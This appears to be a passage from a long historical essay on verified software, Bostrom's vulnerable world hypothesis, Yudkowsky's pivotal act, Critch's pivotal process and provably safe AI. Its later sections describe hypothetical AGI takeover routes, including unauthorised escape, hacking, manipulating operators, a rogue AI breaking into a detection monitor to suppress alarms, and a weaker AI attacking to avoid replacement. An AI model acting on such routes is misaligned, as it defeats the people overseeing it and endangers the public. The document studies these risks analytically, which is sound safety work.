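In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. That is the right question for anyone deciding how to spend a security budget, but neither this study nor HACMS answers it.

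The two results are compatible. In HACMS, the vehicle could operate without its unverified Linux software, and seL4 isolated that software from everything else. The verified code in Verdi and Chapar depended on its unverified connecting layer, so a mistake there could break the whole system. Engineers who can't verify everything should therefore avoid making verified code depend on unverified code, or test the connection heavily where they can't avoid it. Such testing is manageable because the faulty connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. A testing toolkit the researchers built for this purpose could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

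### Why the method stayed rare

Despite these successes, few companies adopted full verification. One obstacle was a shortage of experts in formal methods. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide. Another obstacle was the amount of proof required. The proof for seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code had grown to 480,000 lines by 2017. RockSalt, a tool for isolating untrusted code in a web browser, needed 10,000 lines of proof for 100 lines of code. ARIA also observes that the effort has scaled poorly with system size, and it is betting that AI can change this.

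Existing software is especially hard to verify because its developers did not write it with a proof in mind, so the verifiers must work out from the code what it is supposed to do. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify it and recommend writing a program and its proof together, but most of the software that hospitals and power companies need to protect already exists.

Verification also delays a product's release, and buyers may not pay more to make up for the delay. Society has traditionally not held software companies responsible for the damage caused by flaws in their products. Fisher and colleagues suggest that if it did, verification could become a very good investment in some industries.

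Methods that prove less about a program take less work, so they spread more easily. Facebook's tool Infer checks a change to the company's code in under ten minutes, and developers must deal with any problem it finds before they can submit the change. But it checks for only a few kinds of mistakes, such as failing to release memory that the program has finished using.

### DARPA tries again in 2025

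Eight years after the HACMS paper, DARPA was still trying to persuade the defense industry to use these methods. More than 300 people attended a DARPA colloquium on June 17, 2025, according to the agency's *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders* (2025). Fisher, by then the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, called the technology "tried-and-true" and ready for widespread adoption. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, declared the day of the colloquium "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era".

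On a web page about its *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator*, DARPA claims that its tools can secure "nearly all" of the Defense Department's systems and prove that they have no exploitable vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the HACMS paper, in which Fisher and her co-authors doubted that anyone would ever fully verify all software. Weaker proofs may be enough to rule out many attacks, and components such as parsers, which read incoming data, are a sensible target for them. DARPA attributes nearly 80% of the vulnerabilities in a standard public database to such components, and it has tools that generate secure parsers automatically.

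DARPA is also paying to test its claims in trials on working military systems, starting with the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone. The accelerator offers seed money to toolmakers who team up with defense contractors. In each project, a red team attacks an existing system, the partners apply formal methods to it, and a red team attacks it again. The projects must also record how much effort the work took. That would help answer Jones's question, though only a similar trial of other methods could settle it.

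HigherGov's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025), a listing on a site that tracks government contracts, gives a modest estimated value of $2 million and a period of 18 months. Applications closed in November 2025, so the full results can't arrive before about May 2027.

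## Two arguments that defense is not enough, 2019–2022

Some of the worst attacks don't require breaking into a computer, so DARPA's trials can't show that a world full of verified software would be safe, though they may show whether such software can keep intruders out of a drone. Two writers have argued that no collection of separate defenses will be enough. In 2019 Nick Bostrom proposed that people may eventually invent something that civilization can survive only with pervasive surveillance and much stronger global governance. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that only a single decisive use of AI would prevent a later AI from killing everyone.

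### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

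The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. This means that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, and as a share of population it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when people who dislike surveillance or world government would have good reason to accept them.

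The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing what the law forbids, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose it.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

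Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Direct evidence is hard to find. Some people take the absence of visible alien civilizations as a sign that such civilizations destroy themselves. Nielsen (2023), who calls Bostrom's paper important, begins his notes on it with a passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan dismisses this despairing conclusion as premature. Life may be rare, so the absence of visible civilizations is weak evidence for black balls.

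### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's best-known example, "easy nukes", asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom calls the hypothetical case a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

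A weapon can meet this definition by being very easy to use or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, as in a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers hid missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to attack without retaliation. If the submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each side's fear that the other would strike first could have started a war.

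In that arms race, a country could protect its missiles from a first strike by putting them in hardened silos. But an arsenal large enough to guarantee retaliation would also threaten the other side's missiles, making a crisis more dangerous. This problem came from protecting weapons, so it is a poor objection to hardening hospitals or power stations.

A Type-2b vulnerability involves many people who each do a little damage because they benefit from it. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3. No driver or factory owner could devastate civilization alone, but their combined emissions could do so without anyone intending it.

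Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that careful people fail to foresee. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The explosion reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

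### Why easy nukes lead to policing

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two offer only partial protection.

Bostrom thinks halting all invention would be almost impossible, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Governments could still discourage particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which might make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. He restates the principle of differential technological development from his 2002 paper and extends it to technologies that could devastate civilization without ending it. He admits that the policy makes no sense in his simple urn model, where inventions are balls and the color of each one comes as a surprise. He therefore adds balls whose texture gives a clue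 to their color, some of them joined by elastic so that pulling out one brings others with it.

The policy also has a limit that Bostrom had not emphasized in 2002. It can't by itself protect a world in which the defense is much harder to invent than the weapon, or in which destruction keeps its advantage even after technology has matured. A good enough defense would end a vulnerability, but he suspects that none may be possible against nuclear explosions. If so, the gap between danger and defense in the earlier model would never close, and a 2% risk each year would bring the chance of catastrophe to 87% within a century.

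Bostrom estimates that changing motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. For example, if the number needed for devastation is between one and 10 million, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance that a residual of 8,000 people is large enough is log(8000)/log(10,000,000), or 56%. With 4,000 people the chance is still 51%, a reduction of about 8%.

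Mass temptation is also hard to overcome by persuasion. Suppose that a harmful act saves each person who does it a fraction X of their income, and that civilization collapses if half the population does it. Bostrom guesses that an X below 1% might be enough to tempt half. If greater altruism raised the threshold from 1% to 2%, it would prevent collapse only if X were between those two values.

More specific measures also fail against easy nukes. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep the secret without telling them what it is. If the government closes physics departments, students will wonder why, and some will work it out. Foreign scientists will make the discovery independently. Removing the materials would mean confiscating glass and batteries, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

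So Bostrom turns to preventive policing, the capacity to stop almost any individual or small group before they complete a forbidden act. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from such an act, which would be at least 8,000 people today. The share of attempts the police must stop depends on how much harm one attacker can do. Suppose each of the 8,000 attempts one bombing, and each successful bombing kills 5 million people. It would take 240 successful bombings to kill 1.2 billion people, so police who stopped more than 97% of the attempts would keep the deaths below Bostrom's threshold, though the remaining attacks might still destroy many cities.

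Now suppose that one release of a germ is enough to cause a global catastrophe. Police who stopped 99.99% of the attempts would still face a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1%, they could let through only about one attempt in 800,000. The argument for nearly perfect surveillance therefore depends mainly on weapons that can cause a global catastrophe with a single use. Physical protection might limit the damage from germs, unlike the damage from nuclear explosions, and Bostrom himself recommends better air filtration. If filters and vaccines kept a release from spreading worldwide, the police wouldn't need to be nearly perfect.

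Policing within countries doesn't help when governments are the danger. Bostrom's remedy for a weapon that makes a first strike safe for the attacker is global governance strong enough to prohibit the weapon and inspect everyone who might build it. Some vulnerabilities would need both policing and global governance. If one person with a germ can kill billions, a single country that refuses to monitor its citizens endangers all the others, and Bostrom thinks the others would have grounds to complain even if it refused out of respect for privacy.

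### The freedom tag

Drexler had judged universal policing about as dangerous as the replicators it was meant to stop. Bostrom describes in detail how such policing might work. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI interprets the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and nearby objects. Buterin later returned to the freedom tag.

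If the AI detects something suspicious, it passes the recording to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and people watch the officers for abuse.

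Hardened computers wouldn't protect secrets from this system. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because the cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring a person fell to about $140 a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He uses the $140 figure to illustrate what might become affordable and doesn't derive it from an engineering design. He expects that a working system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

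Bostrom says he chose the sinister name "freedom tag" to remind readers of everything such a system could do. It could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would add a single point of failure, because a bad ideology that took hold there might never face a more successful rival. He mentions these dangers only briefly, saying they are well known, and doesn't judge whether surveillance would be desirable overall.

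Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. International agreements can take decades, and the United States and the Soviet Union failed to eliminate their nuclear weapons even though both knew the danger. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but anyone who later took power could switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before anyone can see the data, and says it remains to be seen how well these would work in practice.

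His immediate recommendations are much milder. They include background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that private buyers don't need their own machines. He warns that these measures would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only temporarily.

### What the critics can answer

Some replies accept Bostrom's worry but dispute where the danger will come from. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain kind of complexity makes civilization fragile, so that a combination of failures could destroy it without any single terrible invention. According to the EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the possibility of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty. An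 earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim 2018), compares the assumptions and remedies of the fragile and vulnerable world hypotheses. The published version treats inevitable fragility as a kind of vulnerable world, so it extends Bostrom's argument as much as it opposes it. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues 2025) continued this line of research on tipping points and linked crises.

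If Manheim is right, a freedom tag would not detect the danger, because nobody would be doing anything suspicious. Hardening each component would help more, but it might not be enough. A hospital's computers could all work as specified and still become useless if a power failure, a fuel shortage and a collapse in deliveries happened together. Hardening could even increase fragility if every hospital depended on the same verified component and engineers then found a flaw in one of its assumptions.

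Another objection is that mass surveillance may turn resentful people into attackers. Bostrom's reasoning partly answers this. If halving the number of would-be attackers lowers Type-1 risk by only about 8%, doubling it should raise that risk by about the same proportion. But this holds only while it is very uncertain how many attackers a catastrophe would require. If a germ needs to be released only once, twice as many plotters means twice as many chances that one gets past the police.

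The most serious objection to the High-tech Panopticon is that it might do more harm than good by making permanent tyranny more likely. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of devastation this century and that the system would eliminate four-fifths of that risk, or 8 percentage points. If permanent tyranny is as bad as devastation, the system is worth building only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 8 points. If tyranny is four times as bad, the limit is 2 points. Nobody has reliable values for any of these quantities. Bostrom replies that building a system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by avoiding the need to rush one into place during a crisis, but that depends on who builds it.

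A more basic weakness is that the easy nukes example assumes a weapon that is cheap, concealable, made of common materials and impossible to defend against. Policing would be necessary if such a weapon existed, but the example doesn't show that one does. Defenders of hardening can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and reject his conclusion if they can show that defenses will arrive in time for the technologies people actually invent. Neither they nor Bostrom can establish whether this will hold for every future invention.

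Some of these ideas were circulating before Bostrom published his paper. A bibliography in LessWrong's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists a 2016 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *Handling destructive technology*. Bostrom thanks Christiano for comments but doesn't cite the essay, so any influence it had on him is undocumented.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Bostrom's argument covers technology in general. He mentions a race to build superintelligent AI only in a note, as a possible Type-2a vulnerability in which a leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) treats that race as the whole problem. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can.

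He argues that developers don't know how to make a very powerful AGI that won't kill everyone, and that they must succeed on the first dangerous attempt because nobody would survive to make a second. He would settle for an AGI that could carry out some great engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably solve it in six months.

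Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer can't solve the problem by building only weak AI. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that five more groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the leading groups all hold back, they only delay the point at which someone less careful catches up. He concludes that someone must use an early AGI for a pivotal act that stops everyone else from building an AGI that would destroy the world.

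His example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run most AI. An AGI would build tiny machines to find and destroy these chips all over the world. He doesn't recommend this, and he calls it a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require. He uses it to test methods of controlling AI. If a method wouldn't work on a system able to destroy every GPU, he thinks it probably won't work on a system strong enough to matter.

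Yudkowsky denies that any "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning an act that would stop all other AIs and that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. If people knew how to carry out such an act, they could do it now without AI. They can't, partly because they would face opponents about as capable as themselves. So the AI would have to work out something that people could not, and an AI that can do that on the necessary scale is dangerous. Checking its plan first wouldn't make it safe, because people who understood the world well enough to predict all the plan's effects wouldn't have needed the AI to find it.

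This reasoning overlooks tasks that people understand but that take too much labor. The seL4 team knew how to verify a kernel, but the proof took about 20 person-years. If AI could write proofs cheaply, it would supply the labor without needing a plan that people couldn't understand, and a proof checker could accept or reject its work. Verified software is therefore a plausible example of something useful and safe that still requires AI. Whether it could be pivotal depends on which dangers it would remove.

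### Would hardening be enough?

*AGI Ruin* lists several ways an AGI could become lethal. The table shows what hardening could do against each, on the generous assumption that engineers had verified all the world's important software.

| Route to catastrophe | What hardening could close | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators let the AGI build molecular machines, and it builds deadly ones | Machines could refuse any design without a proof of safety | Somebody must first specify what a safe design is |
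| The AGI gets online without permission and pays a stranger to mix the ingredients | Escape through software flaws, and orders for DNA that a verified machine can recognize as dangerous | Harmful sequences that the specification doesn't cover |
| The AGI gets online without permission and builds a smarter AI on computers it has hacked | Both the escape and the hacking | Computers that it rents, buys or persuades someone to lend |
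| The AGI manipulates people who communicate with it | Very little | Persuasion, bribery and deception |
| The AGI improves itself until it can escape or manipulate people | Unauthorized use of its developer's computers | Improvements that the developer has approved |

Hardening works best against hacking. A proof covers every input that its model allows, so a cleverer attacker gains nothing by searching for an input the engineers overlooked. Intelligence can still help an attacker exploit whatever the model leaves out, including chips, suppliers and people. Yudkowsky similarly grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, where the rules are simple and known, but expects it to win in any complicated domain that people understand poorly. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who wouldn't understand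 why cold air came out. Human minds are such a domain, and he concludes that "the human operators are not secure systems."

The larger difficulty is that hardening doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition. Even if every item in the middle column worked perfectly, another laboratory could still build a dangerous AGI on its own computers. Hardening can at most help the world survive an AGI that somebody has built. Yudkowsky thinks this isn't enough, because he expects an AGI could design molecular machines that would kill everyone at the same moment. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) came to a similar view. He doubted that good AGIs could protect people from bad ones, because attackers may have the advantage and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. He also thought better cybersecurity was unlikely to solve the problem, and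 that preventing it might take extreme measures.

How much defense helps depends largely on how strong the first hostile AI is. *AGI Ruin* concentrates on systems far more capable than people, but *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why a weaker one might attack. It could overestimate its chances, want something less than control of the world, or expect its developer to replace it soon and prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Hardened networks could plausibly stop such an attack, and its failure might persuade governments to do more. Yudkowsky would answer that surviving a weak AI is little evidence that we would survive a strong one, because new dangers appear as capability grows. That is right about manipulation and molecular machines, but less so about a verified system that isolates one program from another, since its proof doesn't depend on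 the attacker's intelligence.

### Critch's pivotal process

Within two weeks of *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agreed that probably no act by a single institution would be both safe and sufficient, and concluded that no single institution should try. He instead proposed a pivotal process, in which many companies and states each make part of the change and together reach the outcome that Yudkowsky wanted from one act.

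Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and different countries install devices that can disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse if a rogue AI seems to be running on them. The proposal combines hardening with a way to find and stop an attacker, so it does not rely on hardening alone.

Critch had argued against the alternative in an earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). If a laboratory plans to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals will fear it and hurry to act first, perhaps before their own AI is safe. The laboratory must also hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders for the greater good, and its chief executive may wonder when they will turn on him. A process can move in small steps that don't alarm everybody at once. He therefore thinks a process would be safer and easier, though he doesn't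 predict that it will succeed.

In a discussion of the earlier post, a reader objected that showing that such intentions cause problems doesn't settle whether they are worth having, which depends partly on how likely disaster is otherwise. If attempting a pivotal act gives humanity a 10% chance of survival, someone who thinks the chance is 1% without it would want to try, while someone who thinks the chance is 80% would be horrified. Critch's point about rivals means the gamble is worse than it looks, because the plan can lower everyone's chance of survival before anybody carries it out.

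Yudkowsky responded that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Critch had asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough, so he had no answer ready. He shows that how people reach a safe outcome affects the risk, but he doesn't identify an outcome that would be sufficient.

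Yudkowsky also asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether it included protection against attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program changes stored bits by disturbing the memory chips. Another commenter replied that engineers can already build systems that are "effectively" impossible to hack without superhuman AI. Such systems use special-purpose hardware, run only code that nobody can modify, accept very few kinds of input and compare the results of several separate computers. To use Rowhammer, an attacker usually has to run a program on the target, and these machines don't allow that.

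A further exchange identified detection as the weak point in the immune system. To detect a rogue AI, a monitor would have to examine many complicated inputs and receive frequent updates, so it could not be one of those small, fixed machines. A rogue AI that broke into the monitor could suppress the alarm until it had moved to computers that the pulses couldn't reach. A false alarm would also be dangerous, particularly if the suspected AI were in another country. Engineers could verify the mechanism that fires a pulse much more easily than the decision to fire it.

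### A permanent government or one decisive act

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that separate defenses will not be enough, but their remedies operate on different timescales. Bostrom wants lasting institutions because people will keep inventing technologies, and more than one of them may destroy civilization by default. Yudkowsky wants a single act before anyone builds an uncontrolled AGI, because he expects the first one to kill everyone.

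The distinction is less sharp in practice. If an AI burned every GPU, people would still know how to make them and would build more unless someone kept stopping them. A lasting pivotal act would therefore need something like the enforcement Bostrom describes, or would have to give people enough time to work out how to control AGI. Bostrom's hypothesis, in turn, allows for something like a pivotal act, since it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

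This is the concentration of power that d/acc tries to avoid, and Critch's process was an early attempt to do without it. The process is also connected to the next plans for provable safety, since an April 2023 post explaining Davidad's plan for making AI safe links to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

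## Provably safe systems as a plan for infrastructure, 2023–2024

In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed rebuilding the laboratories, weapons and computers that a dangerous AI could misuse, so that they would carry out an action only if it came with a proof of safety. A pivotal act, by contrast, would stop anyone from building such an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro reasoned that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, and that even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem. They called their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle.

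### From proof-carrying code to provable contracts

The plan has four layers, and each depends on the one below. The lowest is hardware that provably meets a specification, such as a chip that runs only approved programs and can't be tampered with unnoticed. The second is proof-carrying code, which the chip accepts only after checking the proof. The third is provable contracts, which are rules that secure hardware enforces before a physical device may act. The top layer is meta-contracts, which govern how people may create or change the other contracts.

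A DNA synthesis machine might have control software with a proof that it never starts the pumps without a valid approval, and a chip that refuses to run any other software. The contract would require signatures from two safety officers for each order, and the meta-contract would let the laboratory change that rule only by a vote of its safety board. If an attacker can replace the chip, the other three layers give no protection.

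Provable contracts extend blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out a transaction automatically when set conditions hold. A machine would be unable to break a provable contract, whereas a company obeys an ordinary contract partly because a court might punish it. Omohundro later argued in *Regulating AGI* that AGI would make regulation by legal liability obsolete, since it could hide its origins and get around computer security.

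The hardware is the least developed layer. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design would not reveal a part that the factory added later, so they want protected factories and chips that are easy to inspect. They also want devices to erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, but they acknowledge that an attacker could trigger this defense to disable the machine. That may be acceptable for a DNA synthesizer, but not for the controls of a power station.

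They expect that deployed AI systems will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would translate what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not make the AI slower, because the advantage of neural networks lies in learning a task rather than carrying it out. They admit that an AI able to translate its own knowledge might have to be an AGI already, and by then it could be too late. Their alternative is to have another AI examine the trained network from outside.

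### Stopping a bioterrorist at every stage

Their main example comes from a survey of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety. In it, a terrorist group uses AI at almost every stage of a plan to release a deadly virus over a crowded area. The first two columns of the table follow the paper, and the last lists what someone would have to define before the check could work.

| What the terrorists need | The check that stops them | What somebody must define |
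|---|---|---|
| An AI to design the virus | It produces only designs that are provably safe for people | A safe molecule |
| Chips to run the AI | Data-center chips run only certified programs, and factories sell chips only after safety checks | A safe program |
| A laboratory to make the DNA | The synthesis machine needs a proof of safety | A safe sequence |
| Drones to spread the virus | The drone's controller needs a proof of safety before takeoff | A safe flight |
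| Automated accounts to spread their message | Each account needs proof that it belongs to a person | Adequate evidence of being human |

The last check comes after the attack, so at most four can prevent deaths. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the terrorists would get through all four once in 10,000 attempts. But the failures would probably not be independent. If the design AI and the synthesis machine used the same faulty definition of a dangerous sequence, one omission would defeat both, raising the odds to one in 1,000. If the terrorists also spread the virus without drones, the odds would rise to one in 100.

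They could also use older machines that don't check anything. The plan therefore calls for global standards requiring makers of powerful hardware to build in the checks. Such standards are a form of control as well as protection. Omohundro discussed the risks of totalitarianism a month later in the Future of Life Institute interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023).

### What to protect first

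Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains those factories need. Securing the chips would protect them from attack, and restricting developers' use of them could also slow the development of the most advanced AI.

Nuclear weapons come first partly because the military staff who guard them follow launch rules written in classified manuals, and an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail those staff. A provable contract would instead build the conditions for a launch into the hardware, but it would protect the weapons only if those conditions were well chosen. The paper mentions that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of American missiles was 00000000. Engineers could have validly proved that the missiles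 would launch only with the correct code, but the code would still have been easy to guess.

Nobody can yet write a specification for "don't drive humanity extinct", so the paper names four easier targets:

- Computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials.
- Blockchains such as Ethereum, from which an AI might steal on a massive scale.
- Private communications, including the procedures for resetting a password or moving to a new phone.
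- Critical infrastructure, where engineers would have to verify how the systems work together as well as each system separately.

This is the most practical part of the plan, because every item would be useful even if AGI were never built. Tegmark and Omohundro say the specification for the first item is "quite easy" to write. But a stolen password is a valid credential, so a computer that met this specification would still admit an intruder who had tricked an employee into revealing one, though it would keep out an intruder who relied on software flaws.

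### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only provably safe systems will do begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from them. From this and the fact that a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find.

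In principle, every finite machine has either a proof of safety or an example of failure, because we could examine every state it can reach. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 states, or about 10^301. The shortest proof that a safe machine is safe might be too long for anybody to write down, and an unsafe machine's failure might be too rare for even a very capable attacker to find. So the lack of a known proof doesn't mean that an AGI will be able to break a system, though a designer who can choose a system with a short proof should do so.

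*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that verifying even a fixed AGI on finite hardware is impossible. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every logical formula, whether it holds in all finite structures. But the theorem covers structures of every finite size, while a particular computer has a fixed size. It also rules out only a method that works for every formula. Omohundro responds to similar arguments by saying that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs to be verifiable, as the seL4 team did.

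So neither theorem settles whether the plan can work. That depends on whether useful systems have proofs short enough to find, and whether the specifications are worth proving. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to supply the proofs and wanted people, with AI's help, to keep responsibility for the specifications.

### The roots they claim

The paper traces the approach to Omohundro's 2013 paper *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Tegmark's 2018 talk *Intelligible Intelligence* and a talk that Omohundro gave in 2023. It also draws on earlier work on verified software, crediting George Necula for proof-carrying code and citing seL4 as an operating system that people verified with "gargantuan effort".

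Tegmark and Omohundro don't credit differential technological development as a source. They cite neither Bostrom nor Drexler, even where the resemblance is close. They suggest that a laboratory might automatically destroy dangerous materials when it detects an intruder, much as Drexler's miniature laboratories would have burned their contents. Omohundro thanks Critch, Yudkowsky and Dalrymple for discussions, so he knew people on several sides of the argument over pivotal acts, but he doesn't say what he took from them. Buterin's first essay on d/acc can't have been a source, because it appeared about twelve weeks after the paper.

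### Guaranteed Safe AI

In May 2024 Tegmark, Omohundro and 15 other researchers published a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It describes a family of methods with three components. A world model predicts what will happen if an AI takes an action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI, or a particular output from it, meets the specification according to the world model.

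Suppose an AI runs a waterworks and proposes to open a valve. The world model predicts the pressure and chlorine level in each pipe, and the specification sets limits for both. The verifier must show that opening the valve will keep them within those limits. Operators don't need to understand or trust the AI, but they need an accurate model of the pipes. ARIA later tried to build a "gatekeeper" on this principle.

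Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
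| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof or bound that people can read and check themselves |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at level 8 or above as giving strong guarantees. A level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak model of the world, because a plan proved safe in a simulator that nobody understands may not be safe in reality.

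The framework asks for less than certainty, which makes it more realistic than the 2023 plan. In one of its examples, the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 92% for a day and 55% for a week. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This helps only if the operators use the interval to find and correct errors in the model, because seven one-day guarantees with the same uncorrected model still multiply to 55%.

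To show the limits of testing, they point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. But the model behind a proof can be wrong in ways that a test would reveal, so they recommend using both testing and proof.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. I think this shows only that a model accurate enough for an attacker is possible. An attacker has to predict the results of one plan and may be able to try again if it fails, while a defender needs a model that covers every plan the attacker might choose.

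Their most relevant example for infrastructure is an AI that replaces old, flawed software with verified versions. It would infer from the old code what the software was supposed to do, then agree on the specification with the people who use it. Consulting them is essential because an AI that worked only from the code might mistake a flaw for an intended feature and preserve it.

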